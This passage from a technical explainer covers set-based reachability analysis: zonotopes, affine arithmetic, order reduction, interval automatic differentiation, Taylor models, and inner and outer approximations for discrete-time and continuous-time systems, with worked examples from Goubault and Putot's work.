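x = 20 − 4ε₁ + 2ε₃ + 3ε₄,  y = 10 − 2ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄.

Taken separately, x lies in [11, 29] and y in [6, 14]. But x reaches 29 only if ε₁ = −1 and ε₃ = ε₄ = 1, and then y = 11 + ε₂ must lie between 10 and 12. The possible pairs (x, y) form an eight-sided polygon of area 100, while the box defined by the two intervals has area 144. This polygon is a zonotope, a type of set that is always convex and symmetric about its centre.

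A program stores a zonotope as a centre vector and a matrix with one column, or generator, for each unknown. Here the centre is (20, 10) and the generators are (−4, −2), (0, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1). To apply a linear map, the program multiplies the centre and every generator by the map's matrix, which gives the exact image. Moore's rotating square therefore has its original width of 0.1 after a full turn, apart from rounding error.

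The program also has to remember which unknown each column belongs to. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) does this by labeling every column. Without the labels, the dependency problem would return. In a control loop, the labels preserve the link between the state and the command that the controller computed from it.

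Labels also tie every result to the inputs. *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* (2009) formalises this reading of affine forms as relations between a program's inputs and its variables. Putot and Goubault (2016), in *Set-based methods in programs and systems verification*, illustrate it with x² − x for x in [0, 10]. With x = 5 + 5ε₁, the better squaring rule gives

x² − x = 32.5 + 45ε₁ + 12.5ε₂ = −12.5 + 9x + 12.5ε₂.

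(The slides have 50 instead of 45.) The graph of the function therefore lies between the parallel lines 9x − 25 and 9x. It touches the upper line at both ends of the range and the lower line at x = 5.

The affine form keeps the slope but replaces the curvature with a strip of constant height. This loses a lot of precision on a range this wide. The affine form gives [−25, 90], while the exact range is [−0.25, 90]. Interval arithmetic gives [−10, 100], so a program that computes both can intersect them to get [−10, 90].

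### Keeping the number of unknowns down

Every nonlinear operation adds an unknown. According to *Self-Verified Extension of Affine Arithmetic*, computing the same nonlinear expression again adds a different one. In the cruise-control example, the network has 100 neurons and runs 50 times in 5 seconds, so one unknown per neuron per run would add 5,000 unknowns.

Programs limit this growth by order reduction. The order of a zonotope is the number of generators divided by the number of variables, and a reduction encloses the zonotope in another of lower order. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) divides the common methods into boxing and absorption.

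For each variable, boxing adds up the absolute coefficients of the surplus generators and uses the sum as the coefficient of a new unknown that affects only that variable. Absorption picks as many generators as there are variables, pointing in independent directions, and lengthens them enough to cover the surplus ones. In the example above, suppose we pick (−4, −2) and (3, −1). The generator (0, 1) is −0.3 times the first plus −0.4 times the second, and (2, 0) is −0.2 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. We therefore lengthen the first by a factor of 1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5 and the second by 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8.

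| | Unknowns | Area | x | y | x + 3y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 100 | 20 ± 9 | 10 ± 4 | 50 ± 15 |
| All generators boxed | 2 | 144 | 20 ± 9 | 10 ± 4 | 50 ± 21 |
| Two absorbed | 2 | 108 | 20 ± 11.4 | 10 ± 4.8 | 50 ± 15 |

Boxing does not widen the range of any single variable, but it discards the dependence between x and y, which matters as soon as a later step combines them. Boxing everything after each step reintroduces the wrapping effect. In this example, absorption preserves more of the shape but widens the ranges of both x and y.

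Whether boxing or absorption is better depends on what happens to the zonotope next. If M is the matrix of the next linear step, Krsmanović and colleagues measure the over-approximation from boxing a generator g as the sum of the entries of |M|·|g| minus the sum of the absolute entries of M·g. For a 45-degree rotation, boxing (1, 0) adds nothing because it is parallel to an axis, but boxing (1, 1) adds 2.83 − 1.41 = 1.41. For each surplus generator, their method uses whichever of boxing and absorption adds less.

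In tests on eleven nonlinear scenarios, this approach produced tighter final sets in almost all cases than any single method used throughout, and took about 10% more computing time on average. The exceptions were two groups of benchmarks, where the suspected cause was an inaccurate linear prediction of the next step.

A reduction can also delete the unknowns that represent the inputs, which loses the relation between inputs and results. In *Inner Approximated Reachability Analysis*, Goubault, Mullier and colleagues (2014) use separate families of unknowns for uncertain inputs and approximation errors.

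### Replacing a smooth function by a line

The program handles functions such as exp, sine and square root much as it handles products. It finds the range of the argument, chooses a line that stays close to the function over that range, and adds a new unknown to account for the largest distance between the two.

Take e^x for x in [0, 1]. The chord between the end points has slope e − 1 = 1.718. The function is convex, so it lies below the chord, and the gap is widest where its own slope is also 1.718, at x = 0.541. There the gap is 0.212. Moving the chord down by half of this gives

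e^x = 0.894 + 1.718x ± 0.106.

With x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁, this becomes 1.753 + 0.859ε₁ + 0.106ε₂. On the shorter range [0, 0.5], the error is 0.020, about a fifth as large. *From Points to Sets* (2026) also uses the slope of the chord this way for tanh, a common activation function in neural networks.

This line has the smallest possible error, but its range is [0.788, 2.718], although e^x is never below 1 on [0, 1]. A line with slope 1, the smallest slope of e^x on [0, 1], gives x + 1.359 ± 0.359. Its range is exactly [1, 2.718], but the new unknown is more than three times as large, so the result keeps less of its dependence on x. The first line is usually better if x appears again later, and the second if only the range matters.

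### Automatic differentiation over a set

Automatic differentiation computes derivatives by running a program on pairs. Each pair holds a value and its derivative, and each operation updates both:

(a + b)′ = a′ + b′

(a·b)′ = a′·b + a·b′

(e^a)′ = a′·e^a

In forward mode, each input starts with derivative 1 with respect to itself and 0 with respect to the other inputs. This mode needs one pass for each input, or a single pass that carries one derivative per input. Reverse mode first computes all the values, then works backwards from the outputs, with one pass for each output. It therefore takes less computation when there are more inputs than outputs.

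The differentiation rules hold for every point of a set, so the program can apply them to affine forms instead of numbers. The result encloses the derivative at every point of the input set. RINO does this with FADBAD++, a C++ library for automatic differentiation. Goubault and Putot chose it because its templates accept any number type, including the affine forms of a second library, aaflib.

For example, let f(x) = x·e^(−x) with x in [0.5, 0.8]. The best linear approximation of v = e^(−x) on this range has slope −0.524 and an error of 0.0029.

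| Step | Value | Derivative with respect to x |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.65 + 0.15ε₁ | 1 |
| v = e^(−x) | 0.5250 − 0.0786ε₁ + 0.0029ε₂ | −v |
| f = x·v | 0.3412 + 0.0277ε₁ + 0.0019ε₂ + 0.0122ε₃ | v − x·v = 0.1837 − 0.1063ε₁ + 0.0010ε₂ + 0.0122ε₄ |

The derivative rule multiplies x and v a second time, so ε₄ appears next to ε₃. The computed range of the derivative is [0.064, 0.303], and the exact range is [0.090, 0.303]. The same pass with intervals gives [0.449, 0.607] − [0.225, 0.485] = [−0.036, 0.382].

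The interval bounds on the derivative contain 0, so the inner approximation of f would shrink to the centre value 0.339. The affine lower bound on the derivative is 0.064, so f increases throughout the range. With this bound and the radius 0.15, the inner approximation is about [0.330, 0.349].

Affine forms do not always bound the derivative more tightly than intervals. Goubault and colleagues consider x₁³ − 2x₁x₂ with x₁ in [2, 3] and x₂ in [3, 4]. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 3x₁² − 2x₂, and intervals give its exact range, [4, 21]. Affine forms do not capture the curvature of x₁² and give [3.25, 21]. The published affine bound corresponds to the much wider [−0.125, 24.375], but it uses an error coefficient of 15/8 where the calculation gives 3/16.

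Affine forms are usually more precise than intervals over many operations. Goubault and colleagues compare the two on Newton's iteration x(k+1) = 2x(k) − a·x(k)², which converges to 1/a, for a in [1.95, 2]. The inner approximation quickly shrinks to a point with interval derivatives, but with affine derivatives it stays almost as wide as the outer one for all ten iterations. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation*, computed derivatives to explain a neural network's output. Zonotopes made the first derivatives up to 4.76 times as precise as intervals did, and the second derivatives up to 6.98 times.

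Derivative code contains many multiplications, and each one adds an unknown. Laurel, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation*, show the effect in a small climate model,

T′ = (Q(1 − α) − e·T⁴)/R,

where T is the global temperature. The starting temperature lies between 275 and 400, and the emissivity e and the heat capacity R are also uncertain. After one time step of 0.025, the bounds on the derivative of the new temperature with respect to the old one are

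- [0.862, 0.978] with intervals,
- [0.868, 1.013] with zonotopes,
- [0.877, 0.976] with their own method.

The last of these is the exact range to three digits. The intervals are too wide because the quotient rule puts R in both the numerator and the denominator, although this derivative only requires dividing by R.

Laurel and colleagues treat each use of the chain, product or quotient rule as one function of several variables. They fit a plane to sampled values of this function, then compute a guaranteed bound on the distance between the plane and the function. This adds one unknown per use instead of one for every multiplication. They also carry an interval alongside each affine form and intersect the two. After twelve steps, only their method still proves that the derivative is positive, so raising the starting temperature always raises the final temperature.

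### Rounding

Rounding both ends of an interval outwards keeps the enclosure valid, but rounding the coefficients of an affine form away from zero may not.

Suppose a computer keeps three decimal digits, and x = ε₁/3. Rounding the coefficient up gives 0.334ε₁, whose range contains that of x, but the rounding changes the relation between x and y = 0.334ε₁. If the program then subtracts y, it gets exactly 0, although the true difference can be as large as 0.00067.

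Stolfi and de Figueiredo instead represent the rounding error with a new unknown. The stored form is 0.333ε₁ + 0.0004ε₂, where 0.0004 is an upper bound on the error of the first coefficient. Subtracting y now gives −0.001ε₁ + 0.0004ε₂, which contains every true difference. Rounding up the coefficient of the new unknown is safe because no other quantity uses that unknown. In a nonlinear operation, one new unknown can cover both the rounding error and the approximation error.

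The centre value in the mean-value formula must also account for rounding errors, so Goubault and colleagues store it as a narrow interval with outward rounding. They use a library with adjustable precision in case these errors grow too large.

### Keeping the curvature

Two richer representations keep some of the nonlinear terms. A *Taylor model* consists of a polynomial in the input variables and an interval, the remainder. Over a given box of inputs, the true value always lies within the remainder of the polynomial. For e^x with x = 0.5 + 0.5ε, a polynomial of degree two gives

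1.649 + 0.824ε + 0.206ε² ± 0.057,

compared with ±0.106 for the best line. A cubic term would reduce the remainder to ±0.007.

Finding the range of a Taylor model is harder than adding up coefficients. Bounding each term of this polynomial separately gives [0.768, 2.736], which is wider than the affine result [0.788, 2.718]. The polynomial increases over its whole domain, and using this gives [0.974, 2.736]. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) lists several techniques for finding the range, including Bernstein polynomials and verified global optimisation.

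The number of terms in a Taylor model also grows quickly with the number of variables. A model of degree five in two starting values and time has up to 56 terms, and one in six starting values and time has up to 792. For a system with several components, the remainder is a box, so rotating it causes wrapping again, but only of the remainder.

A *polynomial zonotope* extends the zonotope in a similar way. Its generators multiply products of powers of the unknowns, such as α₁³α₂, as well as single unknowns. For example, the pairs (x, x²) with x in [0.9, 1.1] form a piece of a parabola, which is exactly

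(1, 1) + (0.1, 0.2)α + (0, 0.01)α²,  α in [−1, 1].

A zonotope can only enclose this curve in a parallelogram. Polynomial zonotopes can also have ordinary generators, each with its own unknown, to hold the approximation errors. A linear map transforms these generators exactly, unlike the remainder box of a Taylor model. Kochdumper and Althoff prove that a polynomial zonotope can represent the set described by any Taylor model.

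A polynomial in 20 unknowns can have about 30 million monomials of degree up to 10. Earlier polynomial zonotopes stored a generator for each of them, while the sparse version of Kochdumper and Althoff stores only those that occur. Multiplying two polynomials with h terms each can still produce h² terms, so order reduction remains necessary. *Ellipsotopes* (2021) describes the usual approach of enclosing some terms in an ordinary zonotope or a box.

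| Representation | What it keeps | Result for x², x = 1 + 0.1ε | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | a range for each variable | [0.81, 1.21] | two numbers per variable |
| Affine forms (zonotope) | linear relations | 1.005 + 0.2ε + 0.005ε₂ | one coefficient per unknown and variable |
| Taylor model | polynomial relations, plus a box | 1 + 0.2ε + 0.01ε² | many terms; finding the range |
| Polynomial zonotope | polynomial relations, plus a zonotope | 1 + 0.2ε + 0.01ε² | products multiply the number of terms; finding the range |

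Goubault and Putot use affine forms for the states, the Jacobian and the neural network, and consider them a good compromise between speed and precision for most smooth functions. They mention polynomial zonotopes as an option when more precision is needed. Because the representation is the same throughout, the unknowns of the starting state carry over into the controller's output and then into the next state, without a conversion that would lose the dependence on them.

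## How are the image and its Jacobian computed in discrete time?

In discrete time, the solution flow applies the function f once per step, so the chain rule gives the flow's derivatives from those of f. A program uses affine arithmetic and automatic differentiation to enclose f and its partial derivatives over a set, and multiplies the derivative matrices step by step.

### The chain rule, one step at a time

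Let x(k) be the state after k steps, and let f_x, f_u and f_w be the matrices of partial derivatives of f with respect to the state, the inputs and the disturbances at step k. The starting state affects x(k+1) only through x(k), so

∂x(k+1)/∂x(0) = f_x · ∂x(k)/∂x(0).

The recursion starts from the identity matrix, the derivative of x(0) with respect to itself. A disturbance w(j) from an earlier step also acts only through x(k), so its column gets the same factor:

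∂x(k+1)/∂w(j) = f_x · ∂x(k)/∂w(j) for j < k.

The newest disturbance, w(k), enters f directly and adds the column

∂x(k+1)/∂w(k) = f_w.

Inputs follow the same rules, with f_u in place of f_w. Each step therefore multiplies all existing columns by f_x and appends one new column for each input and disturbance. With n state variables and a combined total of p inputs and disturbances at each step, the Jacobian has n + kp columns after k steps.

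A disturbance that keeps one unknown value throughout needs only one column. Its old effect and its new effect then add up:

∂x(k+1)/∂w = f_x · ∂x(k)/∂w + f_w.

Whether a disturbance is constant or can change between steps matters when its effects at different steps can cancel. In the system x(k+1) = −x(k) + w(k), a constant w has no effect on the state after two steps, because its column in the Jacobian is −1 + 1 = 0. If w can change between the steps, the Jacobian has a separate column for each step, −1 and 1, and a disturbance of magnitude up to 0.01 can move the state by as much as 0.02.

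A program gets bounds for a whole set by replacing the state with an enclosure of the reachable set, and each derivative with an enclosure over that set. *Interval centred form for proving stability of non-linear discrete-time systems* (Bourgois and Jaulin, 2021) proves that these bounds are valid for systems without inputs. Every run stays inside the state enclosures, so its derivative at each step lies in the corresponding interval matrix, and the product of its derivatives lies in the product of the interval matrices.

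This product can be much too wide, because interval multiplication treats the factors as independent even though they all come from the same trajectory. For example, if x(k+1) = 1/x(k) with x(0) in [0.9, 1.1], two steps return every state to where it started, so the derivative of x(2) with respect to x(0) is exactly 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the derivative by [−1.235, −0.826] at the first step and [−1.21, −0.81] at the second, which gives a product of [0.669, 1.494]. After ten steps, the state enclosure is still exact, but the derivative bounds have grown to about [0.134, 7.44].

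Affine forms preserve some of the link between the factors, since both depend on the same unknown in x(0). For two steps they give about [0.948, 1.098].

Bourgois and Jaulin write that, for a fixed number of steps, the excess width of the mean-value enclosure becomes negligible relative to the width of the starting box as the box shrinks. For a fixed box, they observe that the excess generally grows without limit as the number of steps increases.

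### Two steps by hand

Consider

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.1x(k)² + w(k),  x(0) in [0.9, 1.1],

at first with w = 0. The derivative of one step is 1 − 0.2x. It is positive for all the states that occur here, so the end points of each interval give the exact image.

| Step | State before the step | Derivative of the step | Derivative with respect to x(0) after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.78, 0.82] | [0.78, 0.82] |
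| 2 | [0.819, 0.979] | [0.8042, 0.8362] | [0.6273, 0.6857] |

The exact image after two steps is [0.7519, 0.8832]. The run from the centre goes from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.819. The starting radius is 0.1, so the mean-value bounds are

- outer: 0.819 ± 0.1 × 0.6857 = [0.7504, 0.8876],
- inner: 0.819 ± 0.1 × 0.6273 = [0.7563, 0.8817].

Natural interval arithmetic gives [0.675, 0.958], which is more than twice as wide as the exact image. The mean-value enclosure is 4.5% wider than the exact image. Halving the starting radius to 0.05 reduces the excess to 2.2%.

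In this example, multiplying the intervals adds no over-approximation. The derivative decreases as x grows, and larger starting states stay larger after the first step. Both factors are therefore smallest for the run from 1.1 and largest for the run from 0.9.

Now let w(0) and w(1) each lie in [−0.01, 0.01]. The state after one step lies in [0.809, 0.989], so the derivative of the second step lies in [0.8022, 0.8382]. The Jacobian of x(2) has three columns:

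- x(0): [0.78, 0.82] · [0.8022, 0.8382] = [0.6257, 0.6873]
- w(0): [0.8022, 0.8382]
- w(1): 1

The column for w(0) was 1 after the first step, and the second step multiplied it by that step's derivative, so the effect of an early disturbance fades slightly in this system. If w had the same value at both steps, a single column, [1.8022, 1.8382], would replace the last two.

The outer approximation has radius 0.1 × 0.6873 + 0.01 × 0.8382 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0871. The inner approximation, computed from the lower derivative bounds, has radius 0.0806. The same three columns also bound the robust range, which is the set of states reachable from some x(0) for every pair of disturbances. For its inner approximation, the disturbance terms are subtracted, so the radius is 0.0626 − 0.0184 = 0.0442.

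| State after two steps | Inner | Exact | Outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| without disturbances | [0.7563, 0.8817] | [0.7519, 0.8832] | [0.7504, 0.8876] |
| for some w(0) and w(1) | [0.7384, 0.8996] | [0.7336, 0.9012] | [0.7319, 0.9061] |
| for every w(0) and w(1) | [0.7748, 0.8632] | [0.7703, 0.8651] | [0.7683, 0.8697] |

### Restart at every step, or keep the original set?

Goubault and Putot published two algorithms for discrete-time systems in 2021. The *stepwise* algorithm uses the sets from one step as the starting sets for the next. It begins with I(0) = O(0) = X₀ and then computes

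I(k+1) = an inner approximation of the image of I(k) under f,

O(k+1) = an outer approximation of the image of O(k) under f.

The inner sets are valid because the system can reach every state in I(k), so it can also reach every state that f produces from those states. The algorithm needs only the derivatives of a single step and never multiplies Jacobians from different steps. If it describes each set with a fixed number of new unknowns, the amount of computation per step stays constant.

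The *iterated-map* algorithm treats k steps as one function, the k-fold composition of f, and always applies it to X₀. It computes outer enclosures of the state and the Jacobian with the recursion above, and derives an inner set from them whenever one is needed. Step k+1 can reuse the enclosures from step k, so the algorithm doesn't have to start again from x(0).

For the scalar example without disturbances, both algorithms give the same results to four decimals. The stepwise inner set is about 0.00003 wider because the stepwise algorithm evaluates the second derivative factor over the smaller set I(1). The differences become important with several variables.

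For the 45-degree turn with a 10% shrinkage, boxes grow by about a quarter per step even though every trajectory converges to the origin. Starting from [−1, 1]², the stepwise algorithm with ordinary boxes gives the outer box [−1.62, 1.62]² after two steps. The iterated-map algorithm first multiplies the two matrices to get a 90-degree turn that scales by 0.81. Applying this to the original square gives [−0.81, 0.81]², the exact image. After eight steps, the stepwise box has a radius of 6.89, sixteen times the exact radius of 0.43.

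The inner sets differ even more. After one step, both variables influence both components equally strongly, so the joint inner box shrinks to the centre point. The stepwise algorithm then propagates only this point, so its inner set remains a single point at every later step. The iterated-map algorithm finds the same point after one step, but after two steps it finds the whole square [−0.81, 0.81]², because each component then depends on only one of the starting variables.

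If an inner set is empty in the stepwise algorithm, all later inner sets are empty too. The iterated-map algorithm avoids this because it derives each inner set from outer enclosures alone.

The stepwise algorithm also needs a joint inner set in all n variables at every step, because a box of separate inner intervals could contain unreachable states, and the next step would then start from them. The iterated-map algorithm doesn't need the joint set and can compute an inner interval for only the variable in the safety requirement.

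Skewed boxes, which come from preconditioning, reduce the stepwise algorithm's loss of precision. They are exact for the 45-degree turn, since a linear map sends a box to a skewed box. RINO lets the user choose between the two algorithms and between ordinary and skewed boxes. According to its documentation, skewed boxes affect the precision of the stepwise algorithm, but for the iterated-map algorithm they matter mostly for the plots.

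Bourgois and Jaulin use the iterated map to prove stability. They prove that every run from a box around an equilibrium at 0 converges to 0 if the mean-value enclosure maps the box into α times itself, for some α below 1. For the 45-degree turn, a single step fails this test because the enclosure is larger than the box. Two steps taken together pass it with any α slightly above 0.81.

Tools that compute only outer approximations for systems with neural controllers must also either analyze one step at a time or several steps at once. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), following Sidrane and colleagues, calls the first approach *concrete* and the second *symbolic*. Concrete analysis can be too conservative, while the main difficulty with symbolic analysis is scalability.

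*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes enclosures that cover N steps at a time. N = 1 is the common choice, and the largest possible N covers the whole period at once. Larger values give tighter bounds but need more computation. With an intermediate N, a program restarts less often than with N = 1, so it discards dependences less often, while the size of each computation stays limited.

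### The test model and the honeybees

Goubault and Putot demonstrate the stepwise algorithm on a model with two variables:

x₁(k+1) = x₁ + 0.01·(0.5x₁² − 0.5x₂²)

x₂(k+1) = x₂ + 0.01·2x₁x₂

Here x₁ starts in [0.05, 0.1] and x₂ in [0.99, 1]. The algorithm used skewed boxes to compute inner and outer approximations of the reachable sets for 25 steps in 0.02 seconds.

Ordinary inner boxes would have become empty sooner. The starting radius is 0.025 for x₁ and 0.005 for x₂, and the derivative of the new x₂ with respect to the old x₁ is about 0.02. In a joint inner box, x₁ counts as a disturbance for the second component and reduces its radius by 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.0005 per step. This is a tenth of the starting radius of x₂, so the box would be empty after about ten steps. The true set has only tilted, and skewed boxes can tilt with it.

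Their larger example is a model of a honeybee swarm choosing between two nest sites. It has five variables: x₁ counts the undecided bees, x₂ and x₃ the bees recruiting for each site, and x₄ and x₅ the supporters of each site who have stopped recruiting. For example, the number of undecided bees changes by

x₁(k+1) = x₁ − 0.01·(0.001x₁x₂ + 0.001x₁x₃).

At the start there are 500 undecided bees, 390 to 400 recruiters for one site, and 90 to 100 for the other. The other two groups are empty.

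| | Stepwise | Iterated map |
|---|---|---|
| Steps computed | 800 | 1,500 |
| Analysis time | 1.7 s | 57 s |
| Result | imprecise, diverges later | inner and outer approximations throughout |

The iterated-map algorithm took about 18 times as long per step, partly because it carries a Jacobian along with the state. Its affine forms can also keep growing. The model's six different products of two variables alone add 9,000 unknowns over 1,500 steps, unless the program merges some.

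The honeybee model is especially unsuitable for the stepwise inner sets. Only two of the five starting values are uncertain, so the reachable set is at most a two-dimensional surface in five-dimensional space. It contains no five-dimensional box, skewed or not, for the stepwise algorithm to propagate. The iterated-map algorithm can still find inner intervals for single variables and inner sets for pairs of variables.

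The outer boxes also lose information. Bees only move between groups, so their total never changes and lies between 980 and 1,000. A box with one interval per variable cannot represent this constraint. Once the boxes have widened, they contain combinations with far too many or too few bees, and the next step uses these combinations too.

Goubault and Putot found that the iterated-map algorithm computed the outer approximation slightly faster and more tightly than the method Dreossi and colleagues published in 2016. It also computed the inner approximation.

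These two examples suggest that the stepwise algorithm suits short runs in which all the variables are uncertain, while the iterated-map algorithm suits long runs or starting sets that are flat in some directions. They do not measure how much precision the iterated-map algorithm gains in general, because the test model has only stepwise results.

### Inputs that change at every step

Inputs that vary over time require a lot of computation in the iterated-map algorithm. A system with two such inputs has 200 extra columns after 100 steps, and the algorithm multiplies all of them by f_x at every further step. The total work on these columns therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. The stepwise algorithm avoids this growth because it needs only the columns for the current step.

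Goubault and Putot timed the analysis of a simplified quadrotor with six state variables and two inputs. This model is continuous in time, but its Jacobian also gains columns whenever an input can change. The analysis took 0.87 seconds with constant inputs and 15.56 seconds when the inputs could change at each of the 100 time steps.

Reverse mode avoids the quadratic growth when the Jacobian is needed at only one final time. The program carries one n-by-n matrix back from the last step and multiplies it by f_u at each step to get the columns for that step's inputs. However, it has to store the derivative enclosures from all the steps, and each new final time needs another backward pass. Reverse mode therefore loses its advantage for a flowpipe, which needs the Jacobian at every step.

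Letting an input change less often also reduces the number of columns. In Goubault and Putot's tool, the user can declare an input constant or divide the whole period into a chosen number of pieces, with one value for each piece. An input with ten pieces needs ten columns at the end, however many steps there are. During each piece, the corresponding column follows the rule for a constant disturbance.

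This simplification is not always safe. If the real input can change at every step but the program allows it only ten values, the program covers only some of the possible runs. An inner approximation of the ordinary reachable set remains valid, because the system can still carry out those runs. But the outer approximation may miss states that require more frequent changes, so it no longer proves safety. For robust ranges, restricting a disturbance in the same way can also invalidate the inner approximation, since the disturbance may have a stronger effect when it changes more often.

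The recursion doesn't depend on how f is defined. If a neural network computes some of the inputs from the state, as in the discrete-time Mountain Car benchmark, f includes the network and f_x includes the network's derivatives.

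## How are they computed in continuous time?

In discrete time, a program can enclose the flow by evaluating the function f repeatedly. For most differential equations, the flow has no formula to evaluate, so a program divides the period into short time steps and encloses the solution on each step by a polynomial in time plus a guaranteed error bound. The Jacobian of the flow also obeys a differential equation, so the same procedure encloses it. Goubault and Putot (2017), in *Forward inner-approximated reachability of non-linear continuous systems*, combined these two enclosures with the mean-value theorem to get inner approximations, and their later continuous-time methods all build on this scheme.

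### One time step of the Taylor method

Take a system without inputs, x' = f(x), and let x_j be an enclosure of the state at time t_j. For a step of length h and every s between 0 and h, Taylor's theorem gives

x(t_j + s) ∈ x_j + s·F₁(x_j) + s²·F₂(x_j) + … + s^(k−1)·F_(k−1)(x_j) + s^k·F_k(r).

The functions F₁, F₂ and so on are the Taylor coefficients, and k is the order of the method. The set r is the *a priori enclosure*, a rough set that provably contains the solution during the whole step. The program

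1. finds r,
2. computes the coefficients F₁ to F_(k−1) over x_j,
3. computes the last coefficient over r, which bounds the remainder,
4. sets s = h to get the enclosure x_(j+1), from which the next step starts.

To find r, the program uses Picard iteration. It guesses a box r and tests whether

x_j + [0, h]·f(r) ⊆ r,

as Goubault and Putot write the condition. If the test succeeds, a solution exists from every starting point in x_j and stays in r throughout the step.

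The proof rewrites the differential equation as an integral. A curve x(t) solves the equation if it equals its starting point plus the integral of f(x) from t_j to t. For any continuous curve y that stays in r, whether or not it is a solution, adding the integral of f(y) to the starting point gives a new curve. Since f(y) lies in the box f(r) and the integral covers a time of at most h, the new curve stays in x_j + [0, h]·f(r), which lies inside r by the test. This operation therefore maps curves in r to curves in r. For a smooth f, repeating it brings all these curves together, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem they converge to the only curve that the operation leaves unchanged, which is the solution.

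A natural first guess for r is x_j. If the test fails, the left-hand side of the test becomes the next guess. For x' = x with x(0) = 1 and h = 0.5, the guesses after x_j are [1, 1.5], [1, 1.75], [1, 1.875] and so on. These boxes approach [1, 2] but never pass the test, so programs usually widen a guess slightly before testing it. Here, [1, 2.1] passes because 1 + [0, 0.5]·[1, 2.1] = [1, 2.05].

If no guess passes, the program must shorten the step. For example, the equation x' = x² with x(0) = 1 has the solution 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. From a state x, the test can succeed only for steps up to 1/(4x), which is a quarter of the time left. The program therefore takes shorter and shorter steps and never gets past time 1, where there is no solution to enclose.

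The coefficients come from differentiating the equation repeatedly. The first derivative of the solution is f(x). By the chain rule, the second is the derivative of f times x', which is again f(x). In general,

F₁ = f,  F_(i+1) = (1/(i + 1))·(∂F_i/∂x)·f.

Each coefficient is an ordinary function of the state, so the program can compute it by automatic differentiation and evaluate it over affine forms.

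By Taylor's theorem, the error of the polynomial equals s^k·F_k, evaluated at the state at some unknown moment during the step. The state stays in r throughout the step, so it is enough to bound F_k over r. The set r can be quite loose, since its contribution is multiplied by h^k.

### A first example

As an exercise, Goubault and Putot ask their students to bound x(1) for x' = −x and x(0) = 1, using a single step of order 3.

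Picard iteration starts from r = 1 and gives 1 + [0, 1]·(−1) = [0, 1]. This second guess passes the test, because 1 + [0, 1]·[−1, 0] = [0, 1]. The coefficients are F₁ = −x, F₂ = x/2 and F₃ = −x/6, so for every t in [0, 1]

x(t) ∈ 1 − t + t²/2 − (t³/6)·[0, 1].

At t = 1 this gives [1/3, 1/2], which contains the true value e^(−1), about 0.368. The formula also bounds the state at every earlier time, as a flowpipe requires. At t = 0.5, for example, it gives [0.604, 0.625], and the true value is 0.607.

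A higher order or shorter steps tighten the result:

| Method | Enclosure of x(1) | Width |
|---|---|---|
| order 3, one step | [0.3333, 0.5000] | 0.167 |
| order 4, one step | [0.3333, 0.3750] | 0.042 |
| order 3, two steps of 0.5 | [0.3648, 0.3780] | 0.013 |

Two half steps work well because the factor h³ falls from 1 to 0.125 and the a priori enclosures are tighter. In the first half step, r is [0.5, 1] instead of [0, 1].

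Steps in this example can't be longer than 1, because no interval would then pass the Picard test, even though the solution exists for all time and never leaves [0, 1]. The test multiplies f(r) by the whole interval [0, h], which doesn't account for x' shrinking as x does. In practice, steps are much shorter. Goubault and Putot used order 3 and steps of 0.02 seconds for the self-driving car with uncertain gains, and order 5 and steps that varied between 0.001 and 0.036 seconds for a quadrotor with 14 state variables.

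### The variational equations

The flow satisfies the differential equation for every starting state x₀:

d/dt φ(t; x₀) = f(φ(t; x₀)).

Differentiating both sides with respect to x₀ and exchanging the two derivatives on the left gives

d/dt (∂φ/∂x₀) = f_x · ∂φ/∂x₀,

where f_x is the Jacobian of the vector field at the current state. At time 0 the state is x₀ itself, so the matrix starts as the identity. For x' = ax this is J' = aJ with J(0) = 1, whose solution is e^(at), the flow's derivative found earlier.

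A constant input u enters f directly as well as through the state, so its columns have an extra term:

d/dt (∂φ/∂u) = f_x · ∂φ/∂u + f_u.

These columns start at 0 because the input has not yet affected the state. The columns for a constant disturbance w follow the same rule with f_w. The rules resemble those for discrete time, where each step also adds the newest effect of a constant disturbance to its earlier effects, carried forward.

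The extra term shows when each input acts. In the self-driving car, v' = −Kp(x − 1) − Kd·v. In the velocity equation, the extra term for the gain Kp is 1 − x, the distance still to go, and the extra term for Kd is −v. If the car starts at rest, Kp affects the motion immediately, but Kd has no effect until the car moves because its term is zero. After 4 seconds with Kp = 2 and Kd = 3, the derivatives of the position with respect to Kp and Kd are 0.094 and −0.077. Based on these derivatives, lowering Kp by 0.05 and raising Kd by 0.05 moves the car back by about 0.0086, from 0.9637 to 0.9551. This agrees with the position of 0.955 found above by solving the equations for those gains.

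The variational equations and the original equation together form a larger system of ordinary differential equations. The Taylor method applies to this system unchanged, though the Picard test now needs an a priori enclosure for the Jacobian too. The i-th Taylor coefficient of J is the derivative of F_i with respect to x, times J. The method needs f to have one more derivative than it would for the state alone.

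With n state variables and p uncertain quantities, the Jacobian adds n·p equations to the system. The car has two state variables and four uncertain quantities, so its 2 equations become 10. Goubault and Putot write the starting state as a function of parameters and differentiate with respect to those parameters, so known starting values add no columns to the Jacobian. In their quadrotor example, only three of the 14 starting values are uncertain, so the Jacobian adds 42 equations instead of the 196 needed to differentiate with respect to all 14.

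### The equations for a steered vehicle

Goubault and Putot write out all the variational equations for the Dubins vehicle. Its heading is θ, its steering rate is a, and a disturbance b changes its velocity in the x direction:

x' = cos θ + b,  y' = sin θ,  θ' = a.

The Jacobian has three rows and five columns, for the starting values of x, y and θ and for a and b. Six of the 15 entries are always 0. Another five are simple: the derivative of each variable with respect to its own starting value is 1, and both ∂θ/∂a and ∂x/∂b equal t. The remaining four depend on the heading:

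(∂x/∂θ₀)' = −sin θ,  (∂x/∂a)' = −t·sin θ,

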